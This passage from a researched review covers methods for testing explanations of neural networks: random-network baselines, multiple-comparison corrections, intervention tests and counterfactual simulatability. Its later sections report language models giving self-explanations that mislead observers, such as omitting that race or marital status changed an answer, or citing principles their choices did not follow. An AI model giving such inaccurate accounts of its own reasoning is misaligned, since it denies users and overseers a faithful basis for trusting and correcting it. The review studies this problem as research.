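The test is not necessarily broken if networks that have learned nothing score as well as trained ones. The "papers" feature does fire on "papers", and an explanation that names that word predicts correctly when it will fire. On this view, the test works but doesn't measure whether the network learned the feature or uses it for anything.

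The controls favour this more limited interpretation. Scores fell to chance when Heap and colleagues scrambled the embeddings, and to almost nothing when Chen shuffled the explanations. These drops would not have occurred if the test were broken. The scores do depend on whether activations follow a describable pattern and whether the explanation describes it.

An average score can't show that an autoencoder has recovered what a model learned, because random networks also have predictable features. Averages can also conceal bad explanations. For example, one feature in a fully re-randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues leave open whether autoencoders find something extra in trained models, but argue that aggregate scores do not establish that they do.

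Other methods separate trained networks from randomised ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. Its average scores were 0.801 for trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for a randomised copy, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. The randomised copies also scored above the chance level of 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. Comparing the trained models only with chance would therefore have overstated the effect of training.

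### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general argument from such cases. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose signal appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested very many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

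The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, inferred from a limited sample of the network's behavior. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. When explaining a feature, for example, they might ask "how active is the feature on this text?", allow English descriptions as explanations, and measure error as the gap between predicted and real activation. They should also report their uncertainty and compare the result with a stated alternative, such as that a random network of the same shape would give the same score.

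To test that alternative, they apply the same method to B randomised networks. If T is the score on the trained network and T₁ to T_B are the scores on the random ones, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with Tᵦ ≥ T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. In a design like that of Heap and colleagues, each random network also needs its own autoencoder, so the test requires a lot of computation for large models.

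*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the method on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones well above chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much grammatical information is already in the token embeddings and passes through random layers intact, so the other layers may still contain it.

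The choice of alternative determines what a result means. Shuffled labels test whether there is any relationship, random weights test whether training produced it, and a partly trained model can show when it appeared.

More data won't always show which explanation is right, as with the two rules that fit every "don't stop" excerpt. The paper calls such a problem non-identifiable. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, or asking questions for which they predict different answers.

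### How many useless explanations pass by chance

The salmon's problem also arises when researchers test thousands of explanations. Suppose that 10,000 explanations are useless, and the predictor has an independent 50 per cent chance of being right on each text. Each test has 20 texts, as in *Sparse Transformer*, and an explanation passes with at least 14 correct predictions, or 70 per cent. The probability of passing is

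[C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.058,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k right. About 577 useless explanations would pass. If the collection also contained 1,000 good explanations that all passed, 37 per cent of the passes would be false.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, the division that Yan and colleagues use. To keep the chance of even one false pass below 5 per cent, each explanation's chance of a false pass must be below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. Only a perfect score meets that limit with 20 texts, but 73 correct predictions are enough with 100, so a longer test greatly lowers the share of correct predictions needed.

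Researchers can instead limit the expected share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for features that might indicate whether a film review is positive. The method creates an artificial counterpart for each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with other features but no information of its own about the review's label. A classifier then receives both. If a feature adds no information, the classifier is as likely to rely more on the knockoff as on the feature. The number of features it relies on clearly less than their knockoffs therefore indicates how many it relies on clearly more by chance. With a target of 10 per cent false discoveries, 129 of 512 features passed.

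Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature can also fail the test when its signal is weak or another feature carries the same information. The guarantee also depends on how closely the knockoffs resemble the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor match for activations that are often zero.

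Correcting for multiple comparisons would not rule out the "papers" feature from an untrained network, because its explanation predicts the activations far better than chance and would do so again on new text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats multiple comparisons as the easy case, and effects that exceed chance but are no stronger than those in a random network as the harder one.

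### Functions with known definitions

Nobody knows the correct explanations for real networks, so the explainer's can't be checked against them. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore built more than 2,000 functions with known definitions for *FIND* and asked language models to describe them. The model cannot see the definition and can only supply inputs and observe outputs, as an experimenter does with a neuron.

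Half of the functions in the main set are numerical, and some of these have added noise or give random outputs over an interval. Another 1,000 manipulate strings, for example by reversing a word. The functions most like neurons score how strongly a word relates to a concept, such as road transport, and 60 of them respond to either of two unrelated concepts. Others map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in Asia. The language model Vicuna-13B produces the outputs of the scoring and mapping functions by following a hidden instruction.

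For numerical and string functions, the researchers ran code written by the explainer and compared its outputs with the true ones. To score English descriptions, they gave a predictor the description and three examples, only one of which came from the function, and asked it to choose. Guessing is right a third of the time. These are the success rates for GPT-4, the best explainer tested:

| Functions | Scored by | Chooses its own inputs | Sees fixed examples only | Sees examples, then chooses inputs |
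|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings | code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings | description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concepts | description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent, a model that chose its own experiments, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It often found the general pattern but missed a small region where the function behaved differently. It also tended to begin by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", from which it could learn nothing about a function for arachnids. Giving it a few starting examples largely solved that problem. These results are for 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to what current explainers can do.

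For string functions, GPT-4's descriptions enabled the predictor to pick the right example out of three 82 per cent of the time, but its code reproduced the outputs exactly for only 23 per cent of functions. Some of the gap may come from coding mistakes, but the researchers note that the choice task is more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong descriptions. The 82 per cent would have been harder to interpret without a known answer.

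Known answers can also test the autoencoders whose units are to be explained. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. An explainer could describe every unit of such an autoencoder correctly and still miss most of the features that generated the data.

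Failure on these benchmarks reveals a weakness in a method and can show whether it lies in finding the units, describing them or scoring the descriptions. Success may not carry over to real networks. Every function in FIND has a short definition written by a person, but a real neuron may not have one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes more realistic benchmarks, in which researchers compile a known program into a network's weights or train a network to follow a prescribed explanation. The researchers still choose the mechanism in advance, so a good result does not show how often ordinary training produces such mechanisms.

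## Testing what an explanation predicts about interventions

A unit can carry information that the model never uses. For example, a neuron may be active on every year mentioned in a text while later layers don't use its output. Or so many other neurons may carry the same information that this one makes no difference alone. An explanation can predict the neuron's activations equally accurately in either case. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the unit's activation without changing the input, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

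Activations can be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by the size of a statistical coefficient, then steered the model by changing those features' activations while it ran. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of steering, and had the opposite sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases.

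### Swapping a neuron's value between two sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which also measured the precision and recall of OpenAI's explanations, tests a neuron's effect with an interchange intervention. Suppose that GPT-4 has explained a neuron as responding to years. The test needs a task that depends on the year and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is". It has four steps:

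1. Run the model on a source sentence, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on a base sentence, "The year after 2023 is".
3. During the second run, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and let the model compute everything else as usual.
4. Read the next word. If the neuron supplies the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, it does not rely on this neuron for the year in this task.

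Let b be the base sentence, s the source sentence and z the activation of neuron a on s. The explanation passes for this pair if

τ(M(b) with a set to z) = τ(M(s)),

where M(b) is the model's run on b and τ picks out the relevant part of the output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to groups of neurons as well as single ones. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the concept and swapped the values of the top 1 per cent, then 6 per cent, and so on up to the whole layer. For comparison, they also swapped the values of the same number of neurons chosen either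 at random or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences.

On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. For numbers they had more effect than random neurons, but still much less than the neurons whose activations tracked the words. Swapping neurons could have an effect, since the 20 per cent of first-layer neurons that best tracked the words accounted for 80 per cent of the effect in that layer. But that 20 per cent is about 1,280 neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as its explanation implied.

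A single neuron may be too small a unit for this test. If many neurons jointly represent the year, swapping one leaves all the others at their values for 2023. Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causes. In the middle and later layers, even swapping a whole layer had no effect unless the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together.

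The test can also require more than the explanation implies. The explanation "years" implies that the neuron is active on years, not that its activation differs between 2000 and 2023. A neuron that is equally active on both fits the explanation, but swapping its value could never produce 2001. The model might also use the neuron for some other task, so one failure is weaker evidence against an explanation than one success is for it.

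### Scoring a description of an effect

Paulo and colleagues only require a description to identify what a feature adds to the model's output. They found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature has no simple description in terms of inputs, because it activates wherever such a word is likely to come next. Its detection score was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

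They argue that describing such features by their effects should scale better to more capable models. To describe a feature by its inputs, an explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads to it, which may be very hard in a capable model, but the feature's effect on the output may remain simple.

Their method, intervention scoring, starts with 40 passages that activate the feature, each cut off at the first activating token. The explainer sees ten of them, along with the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers strengthened the feature, and writes a description. For each of the other 30, the subject model writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer model then reads each text followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers measure how probable it finds the description as the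 next words. The score is

S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)],

where z is the description, i is text written with the intervention, g is text written without it, and E is the average over prompts. If the log probability of "reputation" is −4 after the altered text and −7 after the normal text, the difference is 3, so the altered text makes the description about 20 times as probable.

A strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, and those words are trivially easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities:

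σ = E[Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t))],

where p(t) is the normal probability of token t, p′(t) is its probability under the intervention, and the sum covers all tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the intervention changes nothing. For each feature, the researchers adjusted the intervention until σ was within about 10 per cent of a target.

The score passed two checks. Real features scored higher than those of a randomly initialised autoencoder and than the same features with shuffled descriptions. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output.

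In the layer they examined most closely, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The intervention scores were for descriptions written from a feature's effects, while the fuzzing scores were for descriptions of the same feature written from the texts that activate it. The correlation suggests that some features with low fuzzing scores have a simple role in producing output, which an explainer given only inputs will miss. It doesn't show that descriptions that predict activations well are bad at predicting effects, because no single description received both scores.

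### Descriptions written from outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two cheap ways to find out what a feature promotes. The first, VocabProj, doesn't require running the model. A feature corresponds to a direction v in the model's activations, and the researchers convert v into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

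w = W · LayerNorm(v),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to produce token scores and LayerNorm is its usual rescaling step. The highest entries in w are the tokens the feature promotes most directly. The second method, TokenChange, strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a description.

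To test a description, the researchers strengthened the feature it described while the subject model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini read the description and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that matched the description. The researchers also tested each description on inputs by generating sentences from it.

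Descriptions written from activating texts generally did better on the input test, and those written from outputs did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but some were much smaller. Descriptions that combined all three sources usually did best on both tests. For example, one feature activates mainly on text about competitive business and finance, and it promotes words about war. A reader needs both facts to tell that the feature has to do with phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

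The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features on which both had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and complemented each other for 23. For another 23, the output description was more general, and for the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

The output test is fairly lenient. Two random features usually promote unrelated things, so even a vague description may pick out the right texts. TokenChange also has an advantage because it generates descriptions from the same kind of intervention that the test uses.

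Output descriptions can even help explain features that appear never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 of these "dead" features, based on the tokens each feature promotes. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results) and 9 per cent of those from the layers' own outputs. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token, so it is less clear whether the features matter in ordinary text.

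In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that a feature seldom both tracks input tokens and directly affects the corresponding output tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly tracked input tokens and had almost no direct effect on the corresponding output tokens. In the last third of the layers, the pattern reversed. When the researchers discarded features with little direct effect on the output, steering produced roughly twice as many of the intended words.

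A test can miss a predictable effect of strengthening a feature. When the researchers greatly strengthened a feature that activates on "primary", the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A test that looks only for "primary" in the output would reject an explanation that mentions only that word, but a predictor that considers what usually follows it might well predict "school".

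### Explaining visual features by steering

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use an intervention to write the explanation. They give a blank white picture to a model that accepts images, strengthen one feature in the part that processes images, and ask the model to describe the picture.

Steering can correct a common error in explanations written from top-activating images. For one feature, the explainer wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from the top images. With steering, it described thin, intertwining branches with small dark berries, which suggests that the birds just happened to be in the pictures. In other cases, the description from top images named an animal, while the one from steering described the background. The researchers looked at the 300 features on which the two methods differed most,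 so these cases do not show how common the error is overall.

Steering alone was usually the weaker method. In one test on Gemma 3, images generated from descriptions from steering activated the feature more than random photographs 68 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for descriptions from top images. Combining the two methods raised the figure to 84 per cent. All these tests measure whether a description predicts activations, so they don't test whether it predicts the effects of steering on new images.

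### Testing many units together

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (July 2025), Paulo and Belrose call scores based on predicting activations "entirely correlational". They define a causal evaluation as one that tests whether an explanation predicts an intervention's effect. The new tests they introduce are not causal, though. In one, a person or model sees five texts and must find the one that doesn't activate a given feature.

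They do mention a more demanding causal test, which replaces an autoencoder's real activations with predicted ones while the model runs. If the explanations captured everything important, the model should work almost as well as before. They tried this earlier, with mostly negative results. A failure is hard to trace to particular explanations, because many small errors could add up.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons that play similar roles and describe what each group contributes to the output. They estimate a neuron's contribution to a token's score as

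activation × rate at which the token's score changes with that activation.

An explainer describes the pattern of contributions. A predictor reads the description and forecasts how much the group raises or lowers the score of each possible next token, on a scale from −10 to 10. The explanation's final score is the correlation between the forecast and estimated contributions. On eight groups that people had assembled, the explainer model averaged 0.81 and a human expert averaged 0.65. The model had an advantage because its average uses the best of 20 attempts per group.

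These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also switched groups off. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Without the group that ADAG labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 per cent. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Both changes fit the labels.

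The labels were less reliable in a second experiment, which used a prompt that led the model to give harmful advice about leftover pills in 28 per cent of its responses. Switching off "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 per cent, as its label suggests. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56 per cent, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. ADAG had scored its descriptions on contributions to the next token, and these may not determine what a whole response recommends.

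### How interventions can mislead

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls tests of a feature's effect on output the most rigorous kind. These tests can still give wrong answers, partly because the results depend on the strength of the intervention. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that promotes "hair". At moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at high strength it only repeated the word "hair". The description "hair" fits both outputs, but the second reveals little about what the feature does in normal use.

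Puri and colleagues use a score that is vulnerable to this problem. They try several strengths and record R, the share of continuations that contain the described concept at each one. With R₀ as the share when the feature is off, the score is

max(max(R) − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

The formula uses whichever intervention strength works best, and the method does not check that the text remains coherent. It also can't detect a unit that suppresses a concept. Autoencoder features averaged about 0.17 and neurons about 0.01, but the researchers multiplied each neuron's current activation, whereas they set features to multiples of the highest activation found in a large text collection. Some of the gap may therefore reflect stronger interventions on the features.

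Even a moderate intervention can put a model into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose a layer has two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first activation from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. The researchers found that three common intervention methods shifted activations away from their natural values.

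Such a shift is often harmless because later layers ignore it. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, since the output may then change exactly as the explanation predicts, but for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first copies the input x but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, although it would affect the output if it were active. The third copies x and passes it on. We can write the output as

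2h₂ + h₃ = 0 + x = x.

Now suppose a researcher swaps in the value for another input, x′, along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. This adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of them, and the output becomes

2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

The intervention appears to show that this direction carries the input to the output, but in normal operation only the third neuron does so.

One way to detect this is to repeat the swap using only the part of the direction that is connected to the output. In the example, that part is the second neuron, which is zero for every input, so swapping it alone does nothing. Another way is to compare the result with that of swapping the entire layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which swapping along one direction reduced the gap between a language model's scores for two answers by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole layer slightly widened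 it. The paper also notes Wu and colleagues' reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

Interventions can also miss real effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a unit in an artificial model with known features. The unit matched its feature but pointed in the opposite direction. Strengthening the unit pushed the output below zero, and the model sets negative outputs to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Reversing the sign of the intervention would have guarded against this mistake.

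Testing on a single prompt is risky because an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of steering on one prompt may fail on another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

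## Testing explanations of a model's answers on altered questions

Researchers can also use predictions to test the explanations a language model gives for its own answers. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the deciding reason. If it makes the same prediction for a much younger but otherwise identical patient, the explanation was misleading. The question about the younger patient is a counterfactual input. The test measures what Chen and colleagues call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets an observer infer the model's answers to other questions.

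### Inferred and undetermined answers

In Chen and colleagues' version, the observer reads a question and the model's answer and explanation, then sees an altered question. The observer either infers the model's new answer or declares it undetermined. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. The explanation "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so the answer is undetermined.

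People disagree about which other answers an explanation implies. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this also determined the answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation mentions neither animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This can unfairly penalize a model for a factual error. If it wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it can answer "no" about chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, but the test counts this as a failure.

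The test has two scores. Let C* be the set of altered questions for which the observer infers an answer, h(x′) the inferred answer to question x′, and M(x′) the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of inferred answers that are right:

precision = (number of questions in C* with h(x′) = M(x′)) / (number of questions in C*).

Simulation generality measures how varied those questions are:

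generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in C*.

If the observer infers answers to six of ten altered questions and five are right, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. The four undetermined questions don't count, so an explanation that determines a single answer correctly has perfect precision. Generality is meant to reward explanations that apply more widely. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork". But generality depends on how much the questions differ, not on how many there are, so neither score directly penalises an explanation that leaves most questions undetermined.

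Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, and on predicting which of two replies people would prefer. The same two models wrote ten altered questions per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the preference task. Three crowd workers judged each altered StrategyQA question, and could infer an answer to 59 per cent of them. GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers on the preference task because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was fairly low in both cases.

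Average precision was 80 per cent on StrategyQA and 89 per cent on the choice between replies. GPT-4's explanations were about six points more precise than GPT-3.5's. Reasoning step by step before answering made no clear difference to precision compared with explaining the answer afterwards. As a check, the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision on StrategyQA fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so observers were clearly basing their predictions on the explanations.

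No observers made predictions without an explanation, so it is still hard to say whether 80 per cent is good. The models answered 76 per cent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so an observer who ignored the explanations and predicted the correct answer each time might have done almost as well.

### Summaries and medical advice

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) only require the observer to narrow down what a model's output will contain, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. For example, if a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, an observer can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony.

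They used GPT-4 Turbo to split each explanation into separate points and to write three new inputs for it. A new input counts only if it contains something corresponding to every point. Annotators then checked the model's new output, and precision became

(number of points that appear in the output) / (number of points in the explanation).

If the explanation mentions the key event, quotations and dates, and the new summary leaves out the dates, precision is 2/3. For medical advice, the researchers separated points about the patient from points of advice. The new question must include all the patient's details, and precision is the share of the advice that reappears in the answer.

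Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo its original explanation to follow, precision rose to 1. They conclude that the model's failure to follow its own explanations, rather than the method, caused the low medical scores. But the method also worked less well on medical explanations. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57 per cent of them correctly, compared with 96 per cent for summaries, and only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained all the required details.

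The higher scores for summaries also have no baseline. Even without an explanation from the model, most readers would expect a news summary to mention the main event, so an explanation could get a high score for stating the obvious.

### How much an explanation improves prediction

Mayne and colleagues supply the missing baseline. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the new answer. It then predicts again with the model's explanation added. If A₀ is accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

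NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the room for improvement. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so they removed 30 per cent of the errors. The same gain from 0.50 would give an NSG of 0.12. A negative NSG means explanations made predictions worse. The score is unstable when A₀ is close to 1, where a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives an NSG of 0.5.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, and the model has to predict, for example, whether a person has diabetes, earns more than $50,000 or will soon leave their job. The seventh consists of dilemmas for a self-driving car. Five models, including four of the 18, acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. The table shows six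 of the models, and its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
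| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest NSG. More reasoning before answering also made little difference. For the commercial models, explanations helped more when the model had reported high confidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain in accuracy was 17 points at high confidence and 9 at medium.

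The subject of the questions mattered more. Average NSG was 43 per cent on diabetes but only 6 per cent on the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Explanations may also improve predictions only on questions like these, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such improvement for behaviour taken from real conversations.

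Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasons. When the model kept its original answer, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit because the explanations correct a bias. But an explanation could have this effect merely by making the original answer look well supported, and explanations from other models that had given the same answer produced most of the same gain.

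The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger predictor, had less room to improve, and its NSG was also lower, at 23 per cent against 34 for Qwen3-32B. An NSG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the predictor, although the five predictors largely agreed on which models gave the more useful explanations.

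### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened for 5 to 15 per cent of explanations. The definition includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, so these figures may overstate how often explanations caused the errors.

One of these cases is the driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 changed its choice when the sexes were swapped. In the original question, the four men are inside the car and the four women are crossing on a red signal. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choices as GPT-5.2 before and after the swap, and it had also appealed to a principle against actively causing harm.

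An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation called her occupation the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but not race or marital status. When the question was changed to describe a black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned less than $50,000. The explanation clearly omitted something, but because race and marital status changed together, we cannot tell from this pair of questions which of them mattered.

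Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to explain how they use details relevant to the task. The averages do not support the impression these examples might give that models mainly hide social bias. The researchers compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a given detail had changed and when it had not. In the income questions, changes to education and occupation raised the rate, while changes to race, sex and age made almost no difference. For breast cancer, a highly misleading explanation was 1.8 times as likely when the patient's radiation therapy status had changed.

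### How to alter the question

One long-standing way to alter a question is to add a cue, such as a remark suggesting that the user favours a particular answer. If the cue changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause. This is strong evidence that the explanation is incomplete, but each test covers only the cue that the experimenter added. Such cues are also less likely to change the answers of newer models, and when the answer doesn't change, the test provides no evidence about the explanation.

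Other methods insert random words or change one concept at a time. Random words are often irrelevant to the answer, and a single change may be too small to show how a model combines several details. Changing one concept alone can also produce an impossible case. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, and a company executive earning less than $3,000 a month. A model may react to the contradiction rather than to the detail being tested.

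A language model can write more varied questions, as in Chen and colleagues' study, but these may test knowledge that the explanation does not contain. In one example there, a model explained that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The altered question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The observer has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs to predict the answer, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was false.

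Mayne and colleagues take similar cases from real data instead of writing new ones, which keeps the cases realistic. They first sort numbers such as age into a few ranges. For each person, they find others in the dataset who differ in at most two details, and choose a group whose true outcomes vary. A fixed template turns each record into a sentence, so the wording changes only where the details do. Explanations become less useful as the cases differ more. For Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed up to three and then up to five differences.

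Near neighbours are easy to find only in data that comes as a table. Even the driving dilemmas were generated with a program, not taken from real records. A model may also have seen popular datasets in training, and Gemini 3 Pro's output occasionally included remarks about recognising the diabetes data. For questions about social stereotypes, which don't come as a table, Mayne and colleagues had a language model make the changes and told it to keep each case possible. On these questions, NSG fell to 9.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, which could be due to the subject or to the method of altering the questions.

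In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth paired 1,204 questions with other questions about the same Wikipedia passage. They tested three small open models, with GPT-5 mini as the predictor. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. But when the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, the gain was still 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama's own answers. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

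This may be why studies disagree about step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found it less useful than the explanation addressed to the user, at least for the Qwen models. The predictors in that study were given all the relevant details in a few sentences, and the reasoning was five times as long as the explanation. In a reading task, however, long reasoning can direct the predictor to facts it would otherwise overlook.

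Hong and Roth also found that fluent wording did not make explanations more helpful. Exact predictions rose by 10 to 17 points when a simple template quoted the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer, but by only about 2 points when GPT-4o mini rewrote the same kind of evidence as a fluent explanation.

### Human and model predictors

People may benefit less from explanations than models do. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026), gave the same kind of task to 28 volunteers and to two language models of different strength. The questions came from StrategyQA. Language models wrote some of the altered versions, and others were made using set rules, such as replacing a key word with a related one, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact.

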